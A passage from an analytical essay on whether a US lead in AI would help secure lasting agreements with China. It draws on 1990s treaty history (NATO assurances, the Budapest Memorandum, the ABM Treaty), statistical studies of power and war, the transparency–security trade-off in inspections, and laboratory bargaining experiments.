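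Historians still argue about whether the West also promised not to expand NATO beyond Germany. On February 9, 1990, US Secretary of State James Baker spoke to Gorbachev of a guarantee that NATO's jurisdiction would not move "one inch" to the east. Kramer argues that the two men meant only East Germany. The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, still existed, and none of its members was trying to join NATO. The same day, the White House replaced Baker's formula with a "special military status" for East Germany. Gorbachev said in 2014 that nobody had discussed NATO expansion at the time (The American Interest, 2018).

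Shifrinson (2016), in *Deal or No Deal*, finds that American officials repeatedly gave informal assurances against NATO expansion in the spring, summer and fall of 1990. He thinks they told Moscow that the new Europe would include the Soviet Union, while quietly preserving their freedom to build one that the United States dominated. In his view, later expansion broke the "spirit" of the talks. A National Security Archive release, reprinted by Progressive Hub, also says that the discussions went beyond East Germany. *The American Interest* found nothing in the documents to support this.

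Mary Sarotte takes a position between them. In a book extract published by Literary Hub, she describes Baker's words as a "hypothetical bargain", in which Moscow would let its part of Germany go and NATO would stay where it was. In their exchange of letters, she agrees with Kramer that no formal pledge followed (Kramer and Sarotte). But the Hoover Institution's *Not One Inch* summarizes her view that Washington reconsidered the bargain after the Soviet Union collapsed, when it realized it could "win bigger".

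In Maass and Shifrinson's *Correspondence* (2017), Richard Maass thinks Shifrinson has substantial evidence that American leaders made an offer, but that this does not settle whether NATO expansion caused later conflicts or wronged Russia.

Kramer and Shifrinson both accept that no treaty limited NATO's expansion beyond Germany. If Kramer is right, Gorbachev did not ask for such a limit because he could not imagine needing one. If Shifrinson is right, he accepted informal assurances when he might have demanded written ones. Either way, Moscow had no treaty protection on the issue that later mattered most to it. The weaker side in an AI agreement would run a similar risk, because it would have to predict which new capabilities to ask the leader to give up.

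### Ukraine's warheads and the Budapest Memorandum

When the Soviet Union broke up, more than 1,000 of its strategic nuclear warheads were in Ukraine. Ukraine received some concrete benefits for giving them up. The United States paid to destroy missiles, silos and bombers, partly through the Nunn–Lugar program, which funded the securing and dismantling of Soviet weapons. Russia supplied reactor fuel to make up for the uranium in the warheads. Ukraine also got relief from its oil and gas debts, according to the National Security Archive's *The Budapest Memorandum 1994 After 30 Years* (2024). Budjeryn and Bunn record in *Budapest Memorandum at 25* that all the nuclear warheads in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had gone to Russia by 1996.

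Ukraine also wanted protection. In December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain signed a memorandum in Budapest that promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. The text, reproduced in the United Nations' *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine's accession to the Treaty* (1994), did not commit anyone to fight for Ukraine. It required the signatories to seek help from the UN Security Council, where Russia had a veto, only if an aggressor used or threatened to use nuclear weapons. For other violations, it promised consultations.

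CISAC's *Budapest Memorandum Myths* (2024) says that American officials insisted on the word "assurances" because "guarantees" would have implied a promise to use military force. The Clinton administration also avoided a treaty that would have needed approval from Congress, according to Euromaidan Press (2014). The encyclopedia entry *Budapest Memorandum on Security Assurances* reports that the United States considers the document not legally binding, while some Ukrainian legal scholars argue that it is a treaty.

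Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022. A more binding document might not have stopped Russia. It had repeated its promise about Ukraine's borders in a friendship treaty that both countries had ratified by 1998, and it broke that treaty too.

The warheads were less useful to Ukraine than one might expect from their number. CISAC notes that most of the factories needed to maintain them were in Russia and that Ukraine could not afford to build its own. Ukraine would also have lost Western aid if it had kept them. It may therefore have made the best deal available. Persuasion's *When the West Defanged Ukraine* reports that Ukraine's leaders doubted Russia's promises at the time. The deal created another commitment problem because Ukraine had to disarm first.

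### Who dropped which commitments

The years after 1991 are the closest precedent for a secure lead over a major rival. The table compares the main commitments from those years and two older ones that were still in force.

| Commitment | Who gained most | Legal status | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Both at first, Russia by the 1990s | Binding, with a right to withdraw | The United States, the stronger side, withdrew in 2002 |
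| INF Treaty, 1987 | Both | Binding, with a right to withdraw | Both destroyed their missiles, and the United States withdrew in 2019 |
| German payments, 1990 | Soviet Union | Binding | Germany paid |
| Assurances on NATO beyond Germany, 1990 | Soviet Union | In no treaty, and historians dispute them | NATO admitted new members in 1999 |
| START I, 1991 | United States | Binding | It ran its full term, until 2009 |
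| START II, 1993 | United States | Signed but never in force | Russia dropped it in 2002 |
| Budapest Memorandum, 1994 | Ukraine | Disputed | Russia, by then recovering, broke it in 2014 and 2022 |

The United States, the stronger side, withdrew from the ABM Treaty openly and legally. President Clinton had tried to persuade Russia to amend the treaty to allow a limited US national defense, but Russia called it the "cornerstone of strategic stability" and refused, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Missile Defense* (2002). In December 2001, President George W. Bush gave six months' notice of withdrawal. In *Statement on Formal Withdrawal From the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (2002), Bush said that the Cold War world for which the treaty was designed no longer existed and that the United States needed defenses against terrorists and rogue states. He did not accuse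 Russia of cheating.

The ABM Treaty lasted 19 years while the Soviet Union existed and about 10 years after its collapse. Nixon was sincere when he signed it, but his successors had different aims and faced a much weaker rival. The treaty is therefore a historical example of the type shift problem.

Moscow had tried to protect itself by declaring, when it signed START I, that it might leave that treaty if the United States left the ABM Treaty. But in 2002 it stayed in START I, and *U.S. Withdraws From ABM Treaty; Global Response Muted* (Boese, 2002) reports that the American withdrawal drew little protest. Three weeks before the withdrawal, Presidents Bush and Putin had signed a new treaty that would cut each side's deployed warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200. Russia settled for worse terms, as the weaker side does in the bargaining models.

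Russia dropped START II the day after the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty. In *Russia Declares Itself No Longer Bound by START II*, Boese (2002) calls this more symbolic than substantive, because START II had never taken effect. Both legislatures had approved it, but Russia had made it conditional on the ABM Treaty, and the United States had not completed ratification. In a statement reprinted by the Acronym Institute, Russia blamed both the American refusal to ratify START II and the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. Russia was giving up an unfavorable agreement after the United States had removed the condition that made it acceptable, so this was not yet a case of a recovering power overturning the settlement.

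NATO's expansion is harder to classify because historians disagree about whether the United States had committed itself not to expand the alliance. The American position did change, since Kramer points out that the first Bush administration opposed enlargement, as the Clinton administration did at first. He thinks Eastern European governments were the main force behind enlargement. If he is right, keeping such a commitment to Moscow would have meant turning down countries that had their own reasons to fear Russia.

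Russian President Boris Yeltsin objected but could do little. In Budapest, on the day of the memorandum, he warned Clinton of a "cold peace". In 1997 he signed an accord with NATO that he privately called a "forced step", according to the National Security Archive (2024). His signature is weak evidence that the arrangement was durable, since he saw no alternative to signing.

Russia's attacks on Ukraine are the clearest case of a recovering state breaking a promise it made while weak. An essay from the Cato Institute argues that the United States made a rupture likely once Russia recovered by disregarding Russia's main interests in the 1990s. Others regard Russian complaints about NATO as a pretext for expansion. Russia attacked a third country rather than the United States, and an AI settlement that a weak China accepted could fail in a similar way. A stronger China could leave the deal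 with Washington formally intact and put pressure on Taiwan instead.

The commitments that held best called for specific actions within a few years. Germany paid the money it had promised, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed their INF missiles, and Ukraine received its fuel. Promises of restraint with no end date held less well, whether made by the United States or Russia. An AI front-runner could therefore expect a rival to believe an offer of chips or money on a fixed schedule more readily than a promise never to use its lead.

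Even in the 1990s, the United States did not have a decisive strategic advantage. Russia was poor and disorganized, but it had thousands of nuclear weapons, and American leaders worried that some might go missing. They had strong reasons to pay to secure those weapons and to keep Moscow cooperative. The United States still withdrew from the ABM Treaty when the treaty no longer suited it.

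## Statistical studies of unequal power, concessions and lasting peace

A handful of treaties is too few to separate the effect of power from the effects of particular leaders and weapons. Political scientists have therefore compared many crises, wars and ceasefires to see whether stronger states win more concessions, whether unequal pairs of states fight less, and whether one-sided settlements last. Few of these studies directly examine whether rivals agree to limit a dangerous technology, but they do test parts of the argument for a lead.

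### Do states with more nuclear weapons win more crises?

Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, studied crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons. In such a crisis, each side can raise the danger of nuclear war until the other backs down. Kroenig argues that the side with more weapons can tolerate more danger, since it would suffer less if war came.

Kroenig's data cover 20 crises between 1945 and 2001, with 26 pairs of opponents. He counts each pair once from each side, which makes 52 observations, and codes a state as winning if it achieves its basic goals. The side with more warheads won in 14 of the 26 pairs and the side with fewer won in 4, a ratio of 3.5 to 1 before any statistical adjustment. *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, a chapter in his later book, reports that superior states are "over ten times more likely" to achieve their goals.

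With so few cases, small changes in coding matter a great deal. If three of the superior side's wins were recoded as wins for the other side, the score would be 11 to 7. The Cuban missile crisis is hard to code because the Soviet Union removed its missiles, but the United States promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to take its own missiles out of Turkey. The Stimson Center published a comment on the dispute arguing that any conclusion about nuclear superiority depends on a few very dangerous crises, and not on cases such as Congo or Angola, which are on Kroenig's list.

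Higgins et al., in *Survivability Not Superiority*, reanalyzed Kroenig's data and called the result "extremely unrobust". It disappeared when they made other reasonable choices about coding and statistical models. They instead emphasize whether a state could still retaliate after a nuclear attack. The political scientist Charles Glaser similarly objected, in an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable on Kroenig's book, that Kroenig does not overcome the older argument that superiority matters little once each side can destroy the other. Fearon reaches a similar conclusion about a lead in AI.

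### Why another study found no advantage

In the same issue, Sechser and Fuhrmann's *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They studied *compellent threats*, in which a state demands that another change its behavior or give something up and threatens force if it refuses. A *deterrent* threat, by contrast, tells the other side not to act. CNAS (2014) describes their dataset as 200 compellent threats from 1918 to 2001. Threats from nuclear states succeeded about 20 percent of the time, compared with about 32 percent for other states. After adjusting for other differences, Sechser and Fuhrmann found that nuclear states were no more likely to succeed than other states.

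Nuclear states rarely mention their weapons when they make a demand, so the study could have missed implicit threats. *Standoffs*, a chapter of Sechser and Fuhrmann's 2017 book, addresses this objection. Nuclear states' ordinary demands do not succeed more often than those of other states. This is evidence against the view, held by many scholars, that nuclear weapons give a state leverage even when it never mentions them.

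The two studies compare different things, as Kroenig (2013) himself pointed out in an online exchange with Sechser and Fuhrmann.

| | Kroenig | Sechser and Fuhrmann |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | Crises between two nuclear states | Demands backed by threats, between any two states |
| Comparison | The side with more warheads and the side with fewer | Challengers with nuclear weapons and challengers without |
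| Success | The state achieved its basic goals | The target gave in to the demand |
| Result | The side with more warheads usually did better | Nuclear weapons did not help |

If a state with a large nuclear arsenal refuses a rival's demand and keeps what it had, Kroenig would count a win for the superior side, while Sechser and Fuhrmann would count a failed threat by the rival. If the same state then demanded territory from a neighbor without nuclear weapons, only Sechser and Fuhrmann's data would include the case. Both results could be correct if nuclear superiority helps a state keep what it has but does little to help it gain more. Coral Bell thought the West was in roughly that position in the 1950s.

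Sechser and Fuhrmann could separate these situations only because Sechser had built a new dataset. In *Militarized Compellent Threats*, he explains that the two standard datasets on disputes and crises do not distinguish threats that defend the status quo from threats that try to change it. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) notes that researchers have found that nuclear weapons have no effect, a limited effect or a substantial effect, depending on their cases, models and coding. It argues that such disagreement is unsurprising because different crises work in different ways.

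Sechser and Fuhrmann's explanation for their result matters more for AI than the success rates do. They argue that a threat works best when the challenger could take what it wants by force and would suffer little harm from carrying out the threat. Nuclear weapons meet neither condition, because they destroy the thing in dispute and using them would do the challenger enormous harm. But AI might let a country disable its rival's networks and weapons with little harm to itself and without destroying the rival's cities, which would give it the kind of threat that Sechser and Fuhrmann expect to succeed. Their finding is good evidence against expecting leverage from destructive power alone, but weaker evidence against expecting it from the kind of advantage that Aschenbrenner describes.

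Neither study would settle the question on its own, because giving in to a threat during a crisis is very different from keeping a treaty for ten years. The commitment problem can undermine threats as well as promises. Sechser argues in *Goliath's Curse* (2010) that strong states often fail to coerce much weaker ones because the target fears that one concession will bring further demands.

### Is conflict rarer when power is lopsided?

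A.F.K. Organski and Jacek Kugler argued in *The War Ledger* (1980) that unequal power keeps the peace. In their *power transition theory*, a dominant state is usually safe from attack because its rivals know they would lose, and the danger comes when a dissatisfied rival catches up. An older theory holds that equal power keeps the peace, because neither side can expect an easy victory.

One study examined the strongest great powers between 1860 and 1975, using total economic output as the measure of power. Each of its 20 observations covered one pair of states over about 20 years. There was no war in the four where one side was clearly stronger, or in the six where the two were roughly equal and neither was overtaking the other. In the remaining ten, the two were close and one was overtaking the other, and five of those ended in war.

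The six peaceful equal pairs count as much as the four peaceful unequal pairs that proponents of a lead could cite. The pattern resembles the bargaining models, in which changes in power cause more trouble than any fixed level of inequality. However, it is based on only 20 observations from a few countries.

Later researchers used far more data, typically every pair of states in every year. William Reed's *A Unified Statistical Model of Conflict Onset and Escalation* (2000) analyzed together whether a pair got into a military dispute and whether the dispute became a war. Disputes were more likely to begin between states of equal power, but equality did not have the same effect on whether a dispute became a war. This would make sense if equals get into disputes because they are unsure who would win, and the early stages of a dispute remove some of that doubt. D. Scott Bennett and Allan Stam's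 *The Behavioral Origins of War* (2004) tested many explanations of war against each other and also found war less likely when one side was much stronger.

This is some of the best statistical support for the claim that a lead brings peace. But a weak state that has no hope of winning may avoid a fight without agreeing to anything. Many unequal pairs are also far apart and have little to fight about. Researchers try to adjust for distance and shared borders, but it is harder to adjust for how much two governments want the same thing.

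Another weakness of these studies is how they usually measure power. Many rely on an index that combines population, urban population, soldiers, military spending, energy use, and iron and steel production. By 2007 the index rated China well above the United States, although few analysts then thought China was the stronger country. The index does not measure software, chips or the quality of weapons. A two-year American lead in AI would affect the index only if the lead changed the quantities it does measure, such as steel production or the number of soldiers.

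Measures of changing power have a similar problem. In theory, states fight because they expect the balance of power to shift, but most early tests used shifts that had already happened. If a state prevented a shift, the data would look as if it had never faced one. Sam Bell and Jesse Johnson addressed this in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015). They used a statistical model to forecast how the relative power of each pair of states would change, and found that pairs facing larger expected shifts were more likely to go to war.

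This result weakens the case for racing to a lead more than the studies of equality strengthen it, because the United States and China could reach a very unequal balance only through a large shift in power. However, the forecasts rest on slow trends in population and industry, so they only roughly approximate what leaders believed and would probably miss a sudden jump in AI capabilities.

### How long one-sided settlements last

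If a lead did produce an agreement, the stronger side would probably get more of what it wanted. Research on how long peace lasts after a war offers some evidence of how long such terms would last.

In *The Precarious Nature of Peace* (1999), Suzanne Werner studied wars between states since the early nineteenth century and compared several reasons why former enemies fight again. They might have left the original dispute unsettled, lack a way to enforce their bargain, or want new terms because their relative power has changed. Werner found the strongest evidence for the last reason. A settlement reflects the balance of power when the two sides make it, so a side that later grows stronger has a reason to demand better terms.

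By this logic, a very one-sided deal can last as long as the imbalance behind it does. In AI that may not be long, even if the United States gets the lead Anthropic wants. If the United States used a temporary lead to get permanent advantages, it would give China good reason to reopen the deal later. More moderate terms might suit both sides under a wider range of future balances of power.

In *Peace Time* (2004), Virginia Page Fortna examined 48 ceasefires between states after the Second World War. For each point after a ceasefire, she estimated the risk that fighting would resume, given that it had not already. Peace lasted longer after a decisive victory than after a stalemate. At first sight, this supports the case for a decisive lead in AI.

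But victory in war has effects that a lead in AI would not. The loser's army has usually been beaten, and sometimes its territory has been occupied or its government replaced. Both sides have also seen who wins. If China fell 18 months behind in AI, it would still have its army, government and nuclear weapons, and might well believe it could recover. Settlements that followed decisive victories are therefore better evidence of how defeated countries behave than of how a country losing a race would.

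Fortna also found that several terms of an agreement helped peace last, after she adjusted for how decisive the victory was, how deadly the war had been and how strong each side was. These were demilitarized zones, explicit third-party guarantees, peacekeepers and joint commissions for settling disputes. They can make a surprise attack harder, show each side what the other is doing, and keep accidents from turning into battles. A front-runner could offer such measures without first gaining a larger lead.

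One objection is that governments accept strong agreements when they already expect peace. Fortna's adjustments deal with part of this objection, but no researcher can measure everything that two governments know about each other. In later work, Werner was more doubtful that strong terms could save a peace that was otherwise likely to fail. The dispute is hard to settle with only 48 ceasefires, several of them between the same enemies. Peacekeepers and buffer zones have no obvious equivalent for AI, although a joint commission to investigate accidents does.

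### When inspections help one side attack the other

Governments spent about 2.2 percent of the world's output on their militaries in 2016, and most rivals would be better off if they all spent less. Inspections can reassure a side that worries about cheating, but the side under inspection may have good reason to refuse them, because inspectors may also learn things such as where its army keeps its best equipment or how to attack a base. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main obstacle to arms control.

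A workable deal has to reveal enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it learns than keep the deal. Coe and Vaynman call this the *transparency–security trade-off*.

To illustrate their model, suppose A is again the front-runner and B might secretly build a banned weapon. With δ at 0.9 as before, the whole prize is worth 10. Without a deal, A confronts B, which leaves A with 5 and B with 3. Each attempt to build the weapon lowers B's payoff by 0.1 and has a 20 percent chance of success. If an attempt succeeds, B can expect 8. Assume that A's satellites and spies would miss too much for A to accept a deal without inspectors. The table shows what happens if inspections would help A a little or a lot in a confrontation.

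| | Inspections help A a little | Inspections help A a lot |
|---|---|---|
| What A could get from a confrontation after inspections | 6 | 7 |
| What B could get | 2 | 1 |
| Chance of detection needed to keep B from cheating secretly | 43 percent | 56 percent |
| Combined value of quitting, out of 10 | 9.9 | 10.8 |
| Is a deal possible? | Yes | No |

The fourth row adds up the most that each side could get by abandoning the deal. A could attack using what its inspectors had learned, while B could expel the inspectors and start building. A deal has to give each side at least as much as quitting would, and there is only 10 to share. In the second column the total is more than 10, so no deal can do this, even if the inspectors would catch every violation.

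In the same model, a deal does not always require trust. If inspections did not affect the balance of power, B would have no reason to keep the inspectors out, so some level of monitoring would always make a deal possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

Coe and Vaynman's most unequal case is the United States and Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. The United States was trying to help Saddam Hussein's opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. To be sure that Iraq had disarmed, inspectors needed access to Saddam's palaces and to the office that both protected him and hid the weapons programs. Senior American officials took Iraq's resistance as evidence that it was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

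The United States could have defeated Iraq's army without any inspectors, but inspections were still dangerous to Saddam because they offered an easier way to remove him. So a very large lead does not remove this danger. It may increase it, since a stronger country has more ways to use what it learns and less reason to fear retaliation.

American inspectors checking that China was not training a banned AI model might learn where its most valuable data centers were, how to sabotage them and what its military used them for. China would have to weigh that risk while already behind the United States. Chinese inspectors in the United States might learn the algorithms that kept American companies ahead. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that their main results also hold when both sides can arm.

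A lead in AI could make later agreements easier if it came with better spying. Coe and Vaynman find that states limited warships between the world wars, and missile launchers in 1972, because they could watch each other without inspectors. Powerful AI might make satellite images and intercepted messages more useful for this. But Coe and Vaynman expect agreements without inspections to be hardest when a weapon looks like civilian technology, or when a skilled country could build it quickly. They contrast warships with cyber weapons, and advanced AI is much more like cyber weapons.

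Better inspection methods could also ease the trade-off. During the talks on intermediate-range missiles, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place, then realized it could not accept them itself. The two sides settled for less access and used a sensor at a factory gate that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. An AI agreement would need something similar for computing, such as a device that could detect a banned training run without copying the model. Neutral inspectors might also help if China believed that American intelligence agencies could not infiltrate them.

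Coe and Vaynman's evidence comes from official documents and historical accounts rather than a statistical sample. The arms races they discuss account for about 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. But Coe and Vaynman chose the cases themselves, and often had to judge how serious the trade-off was from what officials wrote at the time. Domestic politics could also have prevented some of the agreements.

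### The agreements missing from the data

Researchers can count only the threats and talks that took place. A weak state that expects to lose may give in before anyone makes a public threat, and two governments that expect talks to fail may never begin them. These missing cases create a *selection effect*, which can make power look more or less useful than it is.

Suppose a strong state makes 100 private demands. In 60 cases the other side gives in quietly. In the other 40 it refuses, the strong state publicly threatens force, and 8 of the targets back down. A dataset of public threats would show a 20 percent success rate, even though the strong state got its way in 68 of the 100 cases. Such a dataset can also overstate a state's bargaining power. If the state makes threats only when it is confident of winning, its success rate will be a poor guide to how it would do with harder demands.

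Downes and Glaser, in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, argue that selection undermines both sides of the debate over nuclear superiority. When states can see a crisis coming, those with a poor chance tend to stay out of it. The states that remain are well matched in power and determination, so nobody can predict the winner from the balance of forces. Downes and Glaser separate out surprise threats, because their targets had no chance to avoid the crisis. Kroenig tried to adjust for selection, as did Sechser and Fuhrmann, but such adjustments depend on assumptions about why other states stayed out.

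Counting treaties presents the same difficulty, because the count leaves out how often the rivals tried to reach one. Suppose two rivals sign four agreements in 20 years of equality and one in 20 years when one of them is far ahead. If they tried eight times as equals and only once as unequals, they signed more agreements as equals but had a higher success rate as unequals. Even that higher rate would not show that a lead helps, because the lead might be why they stopped trying. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, recommends asking why adversaries negotiate at all before asking how to enforce an agreement. For AI, a study would have to include the years in which the leader saw no need to talk and the weaker side saw no point.

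### Why no sample contains a decisive lead in technology

Kroenig studied only crises between nuclear states, so even the weaker side could threaten terrible damage. Sechser and Fuhrmann include threats by nuclear states against countries without nuclear weapons, and their period covers the American atomic monopoly. Even then, the United States had to take the Soviet army into account. No state in either dataset had both overwhelmingly better technology and a usable way to disarm another great power without heavy losses.

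The studies of equality and war include much larger gaps in power, such as the one between the United States and a small Caribbean state. Those gaps usually reflect size and wealth built up over generations, so they are a poor guide to what happens when a large country falls behind in one technology within a few years but remains the world's largest manufacturer. Most of the data are also annual, so a lead of several months could begin and end between two data points.

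The closest historical parallels may be colonial conquests, in which small European forces with modern guns defeated much larger armies. The standard data on wars between states mostly leave out these conquests because they count only recognized members of the international system, which many of the defeated peoples were not. Colonial governments signed many treaties with those peoples and broke a good number once they no longer needed their cooperation. If researchers could add these cases, much stronger sides would probably have a worse record of keeping their promises.

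## Experiments on bargaining when one side grows stronger

In a laboratory, researchers can decide which player will grow stronger and by how much, then change one condition and leave the rest alone, which nobody can do with real rivals. The players are usually students competing for a few dollars, so their choices can show whether people respond to a commitment problem at all, but not how often governments would fight over one.

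### A longer future under a stronger rival

In *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), Tingley had 72 students play Fearon's game in pairs. Player A offered player B a share of a one-dollar prize. If B refused, each paid 20 cents, and a lottery gave one of them the whole prize in every remaining round. A had a 30 percent chance of winning the lottery in the first round and 70 percent after that.

For half of the students, the game had a 70 percent chance of continuing after each round. In this version, fighting immediately was worth about $2.13 to B on average, while the most B could expect from peace was $1.56, so B should always have fought. For the other half, the chance of another round was 30 percent, and B should have accepted any first offer of 73 cents or more.

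Each student faced 11 opponents, then faced them all again. In the second run, B rejected 63 percent of first offers in the longer game and 51 percent in the shorter one, a gap that could be due to chance. The difference was clearer among offers of at least 70 cents, of which B rejected 61 percent in the longer game and 35 percent in the shorter one. The prospect of a long future with a stronger rival made people fight more, but much less consistently than the model predicts.

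Some of the fighting in the shorter game happened because A offered too little. The average first offer was 56 cents in the first run and 63 cents in the second, still well below 73. Perhaps many students started from an even split because it seemed fair. But a side that is about to lose its advantage needs more than half, and a front-runner that thought an equal deal was generous could also offer too little.

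The students moved closer to the model's predictions as they gained experience. Officials who negotiate for a living might move closer still, although a government would get only one or two chances to practice on a problem like this. A's power rose in both versions of the game, so Tingley tested the effect of a longer future, not of the power shift itself.

### Smaller shifts and binding promises

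In *Rationalist Experiments on War*, Quek (2015) tested the commitment problem separately from private information, Fearon's other main explanation for war. The commitment problem sharply increased conflict. When power was shifting, private information made no significant difference.

This weakens one of the better arguments for a clear lead, that it would remove doubt about who would win. If Quek's result applies to states, removing that doubt would do little good while the lead was still growing, though it might help once the lead stopped growing.

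In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) varied more of the conditions that matter for AI. In their game, players A and B divide one prize while B is stronger and a second after A has become stronger. If B fights at either stage, the winner takes both prizes.

Suppose, for illustration, that each prize is worth 1, B has an 80 percent chance of winning at first, and fighting costs each player 0.2. Fighting at the first stage is worth 1.4 to B. A can credibly offer at most the whole first prize, because B will later be too weak to insist on any of the second. That offer is worth only 1, so B fights. If A could commit to giving B three-quarters of each prize, B would get 1.5, and both players would do better than by fighting.

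Abbink and colleagues found fewer wars when the power shift was smaller or when A could commit in advance to its second offer. In theory, this commitment should have ended the fighting, but it only reduced it. Fighting also fell when players could exchange messages before the game or when the same two players were paired repeatedly.

When fighting was very costly, war almost never broke out, provided that A offered as much as it could at the first stage. With a cost of 0.7 in the example above, B could expect only 0.9 from fighting and should accept a first offer of that size. The bargaining models imply that a front-runner should make its concessions early, and this result supports that advice. Abbink and colleagues take the result as a hopeful sign for rivals with nuclear weapons.

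Only B could start a fight in this game. The researchers did this to rule out the fear of being attacked, so B had to worry only about the terms it would get later. China would have both worries, so the experiment may understate the danger.

### Fighting now to stop paying for arms

When both sides expect a contest to continue, victory is also attractive because the winner can stop paying to compete. *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2014) tested this with 72 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. Two equally strong players competed for 100 points a round, and each paid 30 points for arms. If both chose to settle, each kept 20 points after that expense. If either chose to fight, the fight destroyed 30 points and a random draw gave the rest to one of them. From then on, the winner took all 100 points each round without paying for arms,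 and the loser got nothing.

In a one-round game, settling was worth 20 points to each player and fighting was worth 5 on average. When the game had a 75 percent chance of continuing after each round, settling was worth 80 and fighting was worth 155. Students chose to fight 27 percent of the time in the one-round game, 63 percent when the chance of another round was 50 percent, and 66 percent when it was 75 percent. Since either player could start a fight, the share of pairs that stayed at peace fell from 51 percent to 13 percent and then to 8 percent.

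This experiment is more relevant to the front-runner, which might prefer to finish the contest rather than settle. It does not address a weaker side's fear of decline, because neither player was growing stronger. In the model, players should fight if the chance of another round is above one-third. Cutting the cost of arms from 30 points to 5 would raise that threshold to three-quarters. An agreement that made the AI race cheaper could therefore reduce the temptation to win it outright, but McBride and Skaperdas assume that the rivals cannot make binding agreements about arms.

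They also assume that a fight destroys the same amount no matter how heavily the two sides are armed. *The Costs of Conflict*, a later study that builds on theirs, argues that cooperation becomes more likely if more arms make a fight more destructive.

### Promises that nobody enforces

People sometimes keep agreements that they could profitably break. In *Commitment Problems in Conflict Resolution* (2013), Kimbrough, Rubin and colleagues put 198 students in pairs for 30 rounds. In each round a coin toss awarded an indivisible prize of 100 points to one of the two players, but either could ignore the result and force a contest in which both spent points to improve their chances of winning the prize. The contest was worth 25 points to each player on average, so a player who lost the toss and cared only about money would never have accepted the result.

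When every pair saw the toss automatically, the losers accepted it 58 percent of the time. In another version, a pair saw the toss only if both players agreed to pay 5 points each. Pairs did this 26 percent of the time, and the losers then accepted the result 78 percent of the time. Kimbrough and colleagues think that paying the fee showed a willingness to cooperate. Because pairs so rarely agreed to pay, they avoided a contest only 20 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent when they saw the toss automatically.

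The players in this experiment had a reason to be patient, because they kept the same partner for all 30 rounds and someone who lost one toss had an even chance of winning the next. A country that lost an AI race might not have that reason, since it might not get another chance if its rival gained a decisive strategic advantage.

The models predict that all pairs facing the same conditions will behave the same way. The table shows how far the students departed from this prediction.

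| Experiment | Version | Predicted conflict | Observed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tingley, second run | 30 percent chance of another round | Never | 51 percent |
| | 70 percent chance of another round | Always | 63 percent |
| McBride and Skaperdas | One round | Never | 49 percent |
| | 50 percent chance of another round | Always | 87 percent |
| | 75 percent chance of another round | Always | 92 percent |
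| Kimbrough and colleagues | Automatic coin toss | Always | 46 percent |
| | Optional toss, free | Always | 59 percent |
| | Optional toss, 5 points each | Always | 80 percent |

People fought less often than the models predict when fighting was supposed to be inevitable, and much more often when it was supposed to be pointless. The models are therefore better at predicting which conditions make conflict more likely than whether a particular pair of rivals will fight.

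Experiments with payments between rivals have had mixed results on whether unenforced promises prevent conflict. Abbink and colleagues cite a study by Erik Kimbrough and Roman Sheremeta in which binding payments reduced conflict and nonbinding ones did not. But *Why Can't We Be Friends?*, by the same two researchers, found that some pairs did avoid conflict through nonbinding payments, and that larger offers worked better. Pairs were 44 percent more likely to avoid conflict when the players had earned their roles instead of getting them at random, partly because people who had earned the right to make offers were more generous. When their offers failed to prevent a conflict, however, the people who had earned that right spent more on fighting. A front-runner in AI whose generous offer failed might likewise become more hostile than if it had made no offer.

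### Why power helps threats and hurts assurances

A state that makes a demand has to convince its target that it will punish refusal and that it will stop if the target complies. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), tested how power affects each belief. In March 2018 they asked 1,028 Americans to advise their government in an imaginary crisis set in 2025. China demanded that the United States recognize its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. China threatened to put pressure on American forces in the region if the United States refused and promised peaceful relations if it agreed.

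The researchers told respondents, at random, that either China or the United States had military superiority in the region. They also said that China had divided other disputed islands with Vietnam in 2020, and had since either kept that deal or pressed Vietnam for more. The table shows how the answers changed, on a five-point scale in the first two rows and a four-point scale in the third.

| | When China was stronger | When China had kept its earlier deal |
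|---|---|---|
| Belief in China's threat | Up 0.40 | No change |
| Belief in China's assurance | Down 0.18 | Up 0.34 |
| Willingness to resist the demand | Down 0.18 | Down 0.29 |

Greater power made the threat more believable and the assurance less so, which directly supports the worry that a front-runner's promises become less credible as its lead grows. But power still helped China get its way, because it increased belief in the threat about twice as much as it reduced belief in the assurance. To that extent, the experiment supports the case for seeking a lead.

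A decisive lead might change the balance. The typical respondent thought China was as likely as not to carry out its threat, so more power could still make the threat much more convincing. Cebul and colleagues point out that when a target already believes the threat, more power may add little to it while further weakening the assurance. Rivals of a front-runner with a decisive strategic advantage would already largely believe its threats, so each additional month of lead might bring it less cooperation than each of the first few did.

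These effects are modest. Knowing which side was stronger explained less than 1 percent of the variation in how much people trusted China's assurance. The respondents were ordinary Americans judging China, whereas the AI question is mostly about Chinese leaders judging the United States. Cebul and colleagues expect power to influence officials in the same direction, and they got similar results from the respondents who most resembled policymakers. Still, the survey measured willingness to give in to one demand, not willingness to sign a treaty and keep it.

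Historical cases show a similar pattern. In *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly (2025) studies efforts to stop nuclear programs in South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran, and argues that when a state makes its threat more credible, its promise not to punish a target that complies becomes less credible. According to Pauly, strong states succeed at coercion only about a third of the time, often because their targets expect punishment even if they comply.

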